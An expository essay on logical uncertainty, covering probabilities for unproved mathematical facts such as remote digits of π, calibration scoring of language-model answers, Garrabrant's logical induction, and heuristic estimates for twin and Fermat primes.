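# Can language models give calibrated probabilities for computations and proofs?

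## What does it mean to give a probability to a fact that is already settled?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that one has not worked out, even though it follows from what one already knows. The decimal digits of π are the usual example. The definition of π determines every digit, but people know only the beginning of the sequence. *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026) gives the record as 314 trillion digits, which took a single server about 102 days. The digit at position $10^{100}$ is far beyond any computation. A sensible probability that it is a 7 is 10%, as it is for each of the other nine digits.

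That answer is supported by the fact that nobody knows how to guess remote digits without computing them, so we have no reason to favour one digit over another. It is also supported by the known digits, which turn up about equally often. In *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, Trueb (2016) counted every block of one, two and three digits in the first 22.4 trillion places and found every frequency within four standard deviations of its expected value. Razeto and Rossi used all 314 trillion known digits as if they were random numbers. They cut the sequence into blocks of sixteen, read each block as a point in a square, and estimated π from the share of points that fell inside a quarter circle. Their estimate was 3.14159313 ± 0.00000035, about as close to the true value as random numbers would be expected to come.

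The 10% describes the knowledge of someone who has not computed the digit, and anyone who has computed it should say 0 or 1. The digit itself is not random. Mathematicians suspect that π is normal, meaning that every block of $k$ digits occurs with a long-run frequency of $10^{-k}$, but they have not proved it. Even a proof would not determine any single digit, because normality concerns only long-run frequencies.

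Empirical uncertainty is different, because thinking alone cannot remove it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running an algorithm that we know. If we are unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin. But we may instead be unsure because the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we have not done so ourselves, and then we only need to calculate. Most real uncertainty mixes the two. An engineer unsure whether a bridge will stand may lack both a measurement of the soil and the result of a long simulation.

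Textbook probability theory covers only empirical uncertainty, because it assumes that the reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what they know. No person or computer can do this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an ideal reasoner with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do if he pressed a button.

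### Randomised algorithms and reference classes

Computing also involves a different kind of probability, which comes from algorithms that make random choices. One example is the Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large primes. To test an odd number $n$, the algorithm writes $n-1$ as $2^s d$ with $d$ odd, picks a random base $a$, and computes the remainders of $a^d, a^{2d}, a^{4d}, \ldots, a^{2^{s-1}d}$ on division by $n$. If $n$ is prime, either $a^d$ leaves remainder 1 or some power in the list leaves remainder $n-1$. If neither happens, $n$ is composite. When $n$ is composite, at most a quarter of the possible bases fail to show this, so the chance that $k$ independent rounds all fail is at most $4^{-k}$.

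That bound concerns the random choice of bases. Take one composite number and put it through ten rounds, over and over: at most about one trial in a million will let it pass, and the number is composite in every trial. The probability that a number which has passed is composite is another matter, and to find it one must also know how common primes were among the candidates. Near $10^{100}$ about one odd number in 115 is prime, so composites start out 114 times as common. Multiplying 114 by $4^{-10}$ gives a risk of up to about 1 in 9,200, more than a hundred times the bound of one in a million. (The real risk is far smaller, because nearly every base exposes a typical composite.)

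The figure of one in 115 is a probability for a settled fact, and it depends on which numbers one counts. Near $10^{100}$, about one in 230 of all whole numbers is prime, compared with one in 115 among odd numbers and one in 61 among numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A single number can belong to all of these collections, which are called reference classes when used to count frequencies. Each narrower class here reflects a little more computation, because someone has checked for small factors. Once the checking is complete, the class contains only one number, and the frequency is 0 or 1. Nobody knows any such intermediate step for remote digits of π, so the probability stays at 10% until the digit is computed.

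According to Garrabrant and colleagues, one mark of good reasoning is that, when nothing else bears on a claim, its probability matches the rate at which similar claims are true. What counts as "similar" is fairly clear for digits of π but much less clear for a famous conjecture.

### Truth, success and answer probability

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It writes by drawing one fragment at a time from those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies on different runs. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Much of that training uses tasks whose answers a program can mark, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues explain in *CALIBER* (2026). Mathematics and programming supply many such tasks. For example, the marking program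 can compare the answer to an integral with the known value, or run a piece of code to check a prediction of what it will print.

Proofs can be checked exactly too, if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how a formal proof reduces an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. In 2013, Harald Helfgott first announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages and passed such a check in November 2026. The computer certifies the formal statement, but a person can still write the wrong statement. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 conjectures to work on and had to discard two of its solutions for this reason. In one, their wording allowed a parameter to be zero, and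 the equation then imposed no real condition.

We can be unsure about three different things when a model is given a problem. Truth probability is the probability that a statement is true. Success probability is the probability that a model will solve a problem it has not yet attempted. Answer probability is the probability that an answer or proof already produced is correct.

The conjecture that P does not equal NP holds that for some problems, finding a solution is far harder than checking one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares this to a Sudoku, which may take an hour to fill in and seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but there was still no public proof at the end of November 2026. The probabilities in this example are invented but plausible. Someone might put the truth probability at 0.95 and the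 probability that a given model will prove the conjecture this afternoon at 0.001. Suppose the model then returns a forty-page argument that P does not equal NP. Researchers have announced many proofs about P and NP over the years, and all of those that experts examined closely have failed, so the answer probability might be 0.02. The truth probability stays at about 0.95, because a true statement can have any number of bad proofs. If Lean then accepts a formal version of the proof, and experts agree that it states the right theorem, both probabilities rise to nearly 1.

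A claim's truth probability can also be lower than its success probability. For anyone who has not looked it up, the probability that the billionth digit of π is a 7 is 0.1. A model that can run programs has a success probability close to 1, because success means settling the claim either way, and a desktop computer can find that digit in minutes.

For questions with a short final answer, two of the three probabilities are the same. For example, the probability that the answer "42" is correct is the probability that the statement "the answer is 42" is true. For proofs, these two probabilities differ.

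Finlay and colleagues express the difference between success and answer probability through what the model has to go on. Let $c = 1$ if the response is correct and 0 if not. Before any working exists, there is only the question $x$. Afterwards there are also the working $z$ and the answer $\hat{y}$:

$$p_{\text{success}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

A model's replies vary from run to run, so one can ask it the same question many times and count how often it succeeds. Its probability of success can therefore be measured as a frequency even for a single problem, much as the Miller–Rabin test has an error rate for a single number. But whether a particular proof is correct or a conjecture is true doesn't change from one check to the next, so frequencies for these exist only across a reference class of similar proofs or conjectures.

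### Scoring a set of probabilities

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture with plenty of evidence but no proof. Basu and Sabin report that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof made with the help of the company's model Claude. People who had given the hypothesis 0.9 and people who had given it 0.6 were both on the right side, and we would need their probabilities on many claims to tell who judged the evidence better.

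Let $p_i$ be the probability stated for claim $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim turned out true (or the attempt succeeded, or the answer was correct) and 0 otherwise. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims given probability $p$, a share $p$ turn out true:

$$P(y=1 \mid p) = p.$$

Discrimination is a separate virtue. It means that true claims tend to receive higher probabilities than false ones, whatever the size of the numbers. Both Khaitan and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues report three measures. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better:

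$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the claims into groups of similar probability. In each group $b$, of size $n_b$, one takes the gap between the mean probability $\bar p_b$ and the share that came true $\bar y_b$, and then averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b-\bar y_b\rvert.$$

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success $i$ received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure $j$, with ties counted as half:

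$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_i = p_j).$$

A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

If claims of some kind are true at rate $q$ and a forecaster gives each of them probability $p$, the average Brier score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is lowest (best) at $p = q$, so forecasters do best by reporting the rate they actually expect. In this sense, 10% is the right answer for "this digit of π is a 7". If sevens continue to make up a tenth of the digits, saying 10% at a great many positions scores 0.09, the best possible score for a forecaster who gives the same probability every time. Saying 50% scores 0.25, and saying 0% scores 0.10.

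Now take an invented model that answers ten questions and states an answer probability for each.

| Stated probability | Questions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.14$. For the Brier score, each correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, each correct answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The two wrong answers at 0.2 add 0.04 each. The total is 1.96, so the mean over ten questions is 0.196. For the AUROC, pairing each of the five correct answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. Each of the three correct answers at 0.9 has a higher probability than four wrong answers, and each of the two at 0.6 has a higher probability than two, so the correct answer ranks higher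 in 16 pairs. The two answers tie in 7 pairs, 3 at 0.9 and 4 at 0.6, and the wrong answer ranks higher in the other 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(16 + 3.5)/25 = 0.78$.

Changing the stated numbers while leaving the answers alone shows what each measure responds to.

| Stated probabilities | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 (as above) | 0.196 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 0.45, 0.3, 0.1 (all halved) | 0.229 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
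| 0.75, 0.5, 0 (set to the share correct) | 0.175 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 for every question | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |

Halving every probability makes the calibration worse but does not change the AUROC, because the ranking stays the same. Replacing the probabilities in each group with the fraction of that group that was correct removes the calibration error, but this requires seeing the results first.

The last row shows a forecaster who knows that the model gets half of such questions right and says 0.5 every time. This forecaster has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong. Despite their ECE of 0.14, the original forecasts are more useful for deciding which answers to check, and they have a better Brier score.

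Ten questions are too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 0.9 to each of four independent claims, at least one will turn out to be false about 34% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. Small groups of claims therefore tend to produce some calibration error by chance.

Calibration also depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose five of the ten questions were school algebra, of which the model got four right, and five were research problems, of which it got one right. The forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated over all ten questions, but is 30 percentage points too low on the algebra and 30 too high on the research problems.

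## How can unproved statements be given probabilities without contradiction?

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes. Logic adds a further constraint, because mathematical claims imply and exclude one another. If two claims cannot both be true, for example, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, spell this out for the sentences of a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For any sentences $\phi$ and $\psi$:

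- if the theory proves $\phi$, then $P(\phi) = 1$;
- if the theory proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $P(\phi \text{ or } \psi) = P(\phi) + P(\psi)$.

The rule that theorems get probability 1 covers every sentence that has a proof, even if nobody has found the proof. A sensible forecast for a remote digit of π gives each of the ten possible values 10%. These probabilities sum to 1, as the addition rule requires, but the forecast is still incoherent. Computing the digit would prove one of the ten claims and refute the other nine, so a coherent reasoner must give that claim probability 1 and the rest 0.

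*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, sharpens the same point with an example. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact is then a theorem, and in formal logic every statement implies every theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Under the probability axioms, a claim is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms leave no room for doubt about any statement that can be proved or disproved, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience.

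### Relaxing the axioms

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. He proposed letting probabilities change through thought alone, and later called such probabilities "dynamic". In one of his examples, the rules of chess already settle whether White can force a win from a given position, but the probability a player assigns to a forced win changes as she works through the variations.

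The statistician Leonard Savage complained that anyone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to obey the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In response, Hacking proposed in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) that a reasoner need be certain of a logical truth only once they know it is one. Someone who has not computed the digit can then give each possible value a probability of 10%. The logician Haim Gaifman developed a related idea in 2004, in which the probability axioms apply only to a limited set of sentences and to deductions the reasoner can make.

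These proposals permit the 10% but give no reason to prefer it. A reasoner who gives 91% to "the digit is a 7" and 1% to each of the other nine values also has probabilities that sum to 1, and knows no logical fact that conflicts with them. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms until someone finds a proof leaves open which probabilities to use in the meantime.

Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 from the philosophy of science. *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells, 1990) explains the standard account, on which evidence $E$ supports a theory $T$ when $P(T \mid E) > P(T)$. If scientists already know $E$, then $P(E) = 1$ and $P(T \mid E) = P(T)$, so old evidence can never support a new theory. Yet physicists counted the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for general relativity. Garber argued that they had learned a logical fact, that the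 theory implies the drift. He added sentences of the form "$T$ implies $E$" to the language and treated them as basic claims that a reasoner could be unsure about.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let a physicist give $T$ a probability of 0.2. She thinks that $T$ will turn out to imply the drift with probability 0.6 if $T$ is true and 0.3 if it is false. When she finds the derivation, the probability of $T$ rises to

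$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Garber showed that such a rise is possible, but his conditions do not guarantee it. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), set out to extend his treatment. Garber's reasoner must also still know every logical truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". This is a demanding requirement, because no known method can quickly decide whether a long formula built from these words is always true.

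### Does doubting a theorem lose money?

The best-known defence of the axioms is a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed. In this argument, a probability is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price. If the reasoner gives 0.6 to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) and 0.3 to its negation, a bookmaker can buy both shares for 90 cents, and one of them must pay a dollar. The reasoner's guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. The bookmaker needs to know only the prices, not any number theory. For the same reason, researchers can test whether a language model's probabilities are coherent without knowing any of the answers.

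Suppose that the prices are 60 and 40 cents, and that the claim has a long proof which the reasoner has not seen. A bookmaker who has read the proof buys the claim for 60 cents and collects a dollar. This is also a Dutch book according to the betting argument, because the claim is true in every consistent world. However, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, cite an objection from Eells that the bookmaker wins simply by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner does not. Someone who has peeked at a coin can win money from us in the same way, and that does not mean we were irrational to give heads and tails equal odds. Thinking harder would have prevented the loss on the theorem, but not the loss on the coin. Even so, if the thinking takes more effort than the bet is worth, the reasoner is better off accepting the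 loss.

A bookmaker who has not seen the proof cannot tell which share to buy. A weaker standard would therefore require a reasoner's prices to withstand only opponents with limited computing power. Hacking and Eells both called for some weakening of this kind. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved statements, and considers markets whose traders have limited computing resources. Logical induction is built on the same idea.

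### Why no program can be fully coherent

No program, however slow, can give coherent probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic. To see why, suppose we had one. We could use it to write another program, $Q$, that has a copy of its own text (a standard construction makes this possible). $Q$ computes the probability that the first program gives to the sentence "$Q$ outputs 1". If this probability is above one half, $Q$ outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1.

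$Q$ always finishes, and Peano arithmetic can prove what any finished program outputs by tracing its steps. If the supposed program gave "$Q$ outputs 1" a probability above one half, $Q$ outputs 0, so arithmetic refutes the statement and its coherent probability is 0. If the probability was one half or less, $Q$ outputs 1, and the coherent probability is 1. In both cases, the program assigned the wrong probability. A program can be coherent on a limited set of questions, such as the first million digits of π, but not on everything that arithmetic can express.

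A program can still keep revising its probabilities and approach a coherent set in the limit. Abram Demski described such an algorithm in 2012. As *Inductive Coherence* points out, convergence alone doesn't ensure good probabilities before a proof is found. A program could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof, and then switch to 1. The paper therefore adds a requirement for cases where a fast program can generate triples of sentences in which exactly one sentence is provably true. The sum of the three probabilities must approach 1, even when the proofs are still far too hard to find. Logical induction meets this requirement and many others.

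### Prices that no fast trader can beat

In the theory, the reasoner has a finite list $D_n$ of proved sentences on day $n$, and the list only grows. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Each day the reasoner also assigns every sentence $\phi$ a probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, which is also the price at which it will buy or sell a share that pays one dollar if $\phi$ is true.

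A trader is a betting rule that specifies each day how many shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences, based on prices up to and including that day's. Only efficient traders count, which means that a program can write down the rule for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices changes the number of shares traded only slightly.

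Many of a trader's shares may concern sentences that nobody has settled, so we need a way to value them. Let $W$ be any assignment of true (1) and false (0) to sentences that agrees with the theorems in $D_n$ and respects "and", "or" and "not". If the trader bought $\xi_{m,i}$ shares of sentence $\phi_{m,i}$ on day $m$ (a negative number means a sale), its net worth on day $n$ according to $W$ is

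$$V_n(W) = \sum_{m \le n} \sum_i \xi_{m,i}\,\bigl(W(\phi_{m,i}) - \mathbb{P}_m(\phi_{m,i})\bigr).$$

A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such assignments, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

This way of valuing shares rewards traders for spotting inconsistencies, even among sentences that are never proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two unprovable sentences for which "at least one is true" is a theorem. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, paying 5 dollars in total. Once the theorem is proved, these shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining assignment of truth values.

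The algorithm must still find prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and there are infinitely many such traders. It lists them and introduces the $k$-th on day $k$. It makes copies of each trader with loss limits of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, scaling down any order that could break the limit. It then combines all the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader $k$ with limit $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so the combined trader can never lose more than 2 dollars.

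Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the combined trader's order is to buy $0.4 - p$ shares when the price is $p$. At a price of 0.4 it does not trade. If it would instead buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 1, since a share that costs a dollar cannot make a profit. With many sentences, a rule can raise the price of whatever the trader buys and lower the price of whatever it sells, within the limits of 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars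 on day $n$, whichever sentences are true.

The combined trader's total gains over all time are therefore at most 1 dollar. If any single efficient trader could win without limit while risking a bounded amount, its weighted share would eventually push the combined trader's gains above 1 dollar. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Continuity also lets the market price sentences about its own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would make money at any price. A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, so there is a price at which it does neither. If there is one such sentence for each day, their prices approach 50 cents over time.

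### What the criterion guarantees

Every guarantee comes from the same kind of argument: if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could profit for ever from the fault. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. So every price settles to a limit,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi),$$

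and similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent. Theorems end at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute ends strictly between the two.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof in Peano arithmetic, its probability would therefore never approach 1, even as the stream of theorems confirmed it for one even number after another. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that belief in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner checks all its instances. No computable method can meet this requirement while also being coherent in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues dropped it.

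The next guarantee concerns what happens before proofs arrive. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to 1.$$

Imagine a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though arithmetic cannot prove that it always does. Running the program on an input $n$ proves the claim for that input, but may take billions of days. For large enough $n$, the probability assigned to "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" will still be close to 1 by day $n$. The probabilities of the three outputs will also sum to nearly 1, even if nobody can tell which is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of his others.

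Some sequences contain no pattern that an efficient trader can use. Suppose that the sentences are true with long-run frequency $p$, and that the frequency stays the same on every infinite selection that one can make efficiently, even with the help of past and present prices. The sentences then look random to the reasoner, although logic settles every one of them, and

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to p.$$

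Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Take any efficiently generated sequence of sentences that the theory can settle, and consider those whose price on their own day lies between $a$ and $b$. If there are infinitely many of them, and the share that is true approaches a limit, the limit lies between $a$ and $b$. (The exact theorem gives less weight to prices near the ends of the interval.)

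The condition about a limit is needed because many claims can be true or false together. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where every sentence in a cluster is true if a certain remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But a cluster of a million sentences makes up 90% of all the sentences so far, so at the end of it at least 90% are true or at least 90% are false. A reasoner who always said 50% is then off by at least 40 percentage points. Poor measured calibration can therefore come from related questions rather than bad judgement.

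### A trader in digits of π

Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that the nth digit in a sequence of very remote digits of π is a 7, where the positions grow so fast that no efficient trader can compute the digits in time. Assume that sevens make up a tenth of these digits and that no efficient rule can pick out positions where they are more or less common. Suppose the market keeps pricing these claims at 5 cents.

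A trader can profit by buying one share when the price is 6 cents or less and nothing when it is 8 cents or more. In between, its order shrinks steadily as the price rises, so it buys half a share at 7 cents. It never holds more than one unsettled share, and it waits for the stream of theorems to settle old claims before buying again. In the long run a tenth of its shares pay a dollar, so it receives an average of 10 cents per share after paying less than 8.

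The early digits of π are easy to compute, so they can stand in for much later ones. The table shows the result of buying one share in "this digit is a 7" for each of the first decimal places.

| Digits | Sevens | Profit at 5 cents a share (dollars) | Profit at 10 cents a share (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 45 | −5 |
| 10,000 | 970 | 470 | −30 |
| 1,000,000 | 99,800 | 49,800 | −200 |

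If the price stays at 5 cents, the trader's profit grows in proportion to the number of digits. An unlucky run can cause early losses, but they stay bounded because the share of sevens approaches a tenth. This trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 5 cents.

The algorithm counters the trader by raising the price to about 8 cents, where the trader stops buying. Other traders on the list buy below 9 cents, or below 9.9, and push the price up. Traders who sell push it down from above, so it approaches 10 cents.

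At 10 cents, the buyer in the table has lost 200 dollars after a million digits, so a seller would be 200 dollars ahead. Chance easily explains a gain of this size, since the number of sevens in a million random digits typically differs from 100,000 by about 300. If the digits continue to behave like random ones, the seller's balance will swing ever further in both directions. The seller does not exploit the market, because its losses would then have no limit.

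### Objections

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with arbitrary prices. In the construction, the combined trader can gain at most 1 dollar and lose at most 2, so the copy of trader $k$ with loss limit $b$ can never win more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list, with a loss limit of 1 dollar, the bound is about $8 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. The trader from the last example, earning a few cents per share, might have to trade for an extremely long time before the bound forced the price to change.

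No construction can provide a computable deadline for every sentence. Suppose we could compute, for any sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price must exceed that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever too low after a deadline, because we would eventually find one or the other. No program can decide provability in general, so such deadlines can't be computed. A guarantee for all of arithmetic must therefore be weak about timing, but this leaves open whether a method for a narrower field could do better.

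The algorithm is also too slow for practical use. To set a day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. With only 100 sentences, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry out that method exactly, but machine learning often uses the idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. In 2016 they suggested that a small market of very fast traders might work well in a limited field, but they left the experiment to others. The comparison supports logical induction as a standard for good reasoning,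 but it does not give us probabilities we can use today.

The most important objection for famous conjectures is that the theory guarantees nothing about a single statement on a given day. On day one million, a logical inductor may assign Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 2% or 98%. Nor can we direct the algorithm to work on that question. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that a sentence belongs to many sequences at once. "This program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs both to the sequence of claims about the program's output on different inputs and to the sequence of claims about different outputs on input 32. The theorems apply to each sequence, so together they constrain the sentence's probability. This works better for the millionth output of a program than for a conjecture with few closely related statements, which is again the problem of choosing a reference class. The constraints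 also apply only in the long run, and two logical inductors that list their traders in a different order can disagree for any finite time.

The twin prime conjecture, which is unproved, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In a 2014 paper, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound. *Logical Induction* opens with the question of how much Zhang's proof should have raised confidence in the conjecture. A logical inductor would assign the conjecture a probability before and after the proof, but no theorem in *Logical Induction* specifies how large the change should be. Heuristic estimators, which turn informal arguments about a claim into a number, address that question more directly.

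## What can justify a probability before there is a proof?

Number theorists were confident of the twin prime conjecture long before Zhang's theorem, because a short calculation predicts how many twin primes there should be. It starts from a proved result, the prime number theorem: near a large number $N$, about one whole number in $\ln N$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. To count twin primes, we also need the chance that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime, and nobody can derive that exactly.

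*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes how mathematicians estimate probabilities without a proof. When they know the probabilities of two events but know of no connection between them, they multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen, and they revise the estimate if they find a connection. The paper calls this the presumption of independence. For twin primes, it gives a chance of about $1/\ln^2 x$ that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime. Over the numbers up to $N$, these chances add up to roughly $N/\ln^2 N$, which grows without limit, so we should expect infinitely many twin primes.

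Some connections are easy to find. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but $x$ and $x+2$ are both odd half the time, so the estimate has to double. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with chance 4/9, while $x$ and $x+2$ do so with chance 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Repeating this for every prime gives a correction of

$$2 \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{15}{16} \times \frac{35}{36} \times \cdots \approx 1.32.$$

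Up to 100 million, the uncorrected chances add up to about 333,500 pairs and the corrected ones to about 440,400. The true count is 440,312.

Much less than this has been proved. 韩 (2026) reports in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that the best result in early September 2026 was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. Zhang's theorem gives no new reason to think that $x$ being prime makes $x+2$ more or less likely to be prime, so the calculated estimate doesn't change. Someone who already trusted the calculation should have become only slightly more confident.

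### The random model of the primes

In 1936 Harald Cramér turned this style of reasoning into a model, a random set that includes each whole number $x$ above 2 with probability $1/\ln x$, independently of the others. If a statement holds for almost every such set, it is probably true of the primes.

The model fails when the numbers share some structure. It predicts, with probability 1, that $x$ and $x+1$ are both prime for infinitely many $x$, but one of them is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) gives the example of $3^n-1$, which the model makes prime with probability about $1/(n \ln 3)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the model predicts infinitely many primes of this form, but every such number is even, so the only prime is 2.

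Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. For example, the corrected estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about 1.6. There are four, and if the pairs fell at random, four or more would occur about 7% of the time. The second is the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns the estimate. The probabilities cover only the first kind, so a heuristic estimate of 100% can still be wrong, as it is for $x$ and $x+1$.

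Treating outcomes as random can also leave the answer uncertain. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? If each of the $2^{256}$ inputs independently has a $2^{-256}$ chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about $1-1/e$, or 63%.

### How likely is another Fermat prime?

The Fermat numbers are $F_n = 2^{2^n}+1$. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are all prime, and Fermat believed that the rest were too. Under the random model, the chance that $F_n$ is prime is

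$$\frac{1}{\ln F_n} \approx \frac{1}{2^n \ln 2},$$

which halves at each step. The expected number of primes from $F_5$ onwards is then

$$\sum_{n \ge 5} \frac{1}{2^n \ln 2} = \frac{1}{16 \ln 2} \approx 0.09.$$

The same method gives the opposite answer for Mersenne numbers, which have the form $2^p-1$ with $p$ prime. *Primes Generated by Recurrence Sequences* explains that the chance of such a number being prime is about $1/(p \ln 2)$. The sum of these chances over all primes $p$ is infinite, so we should expect infinitely many Mersenne primes.

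Euler showed in 1732 that $F_5 = 641 \times 6{,}700{,}417$, and mathematicians have since shown that every Fermat number from $F_5$ to $F_{32}$ is composite. MathWorld lists only $F_5$ to $F_{11}$ as completely factored as of 2026. Some of the others have no known factor but are known to be composite from Pépin's test, which uses the fact that, for $n \ge 1$, $F_n$ is prime exactly when it divides $3^{(F_n-1)/2}+1$. The first open case is $F_{33}$, which has 2,585,827,973 digits according to John D. Cook. The expected number of primes from $F_{33}$ on is $1/(2^{32} \ln 2)$, or about 3 in 10 billion.

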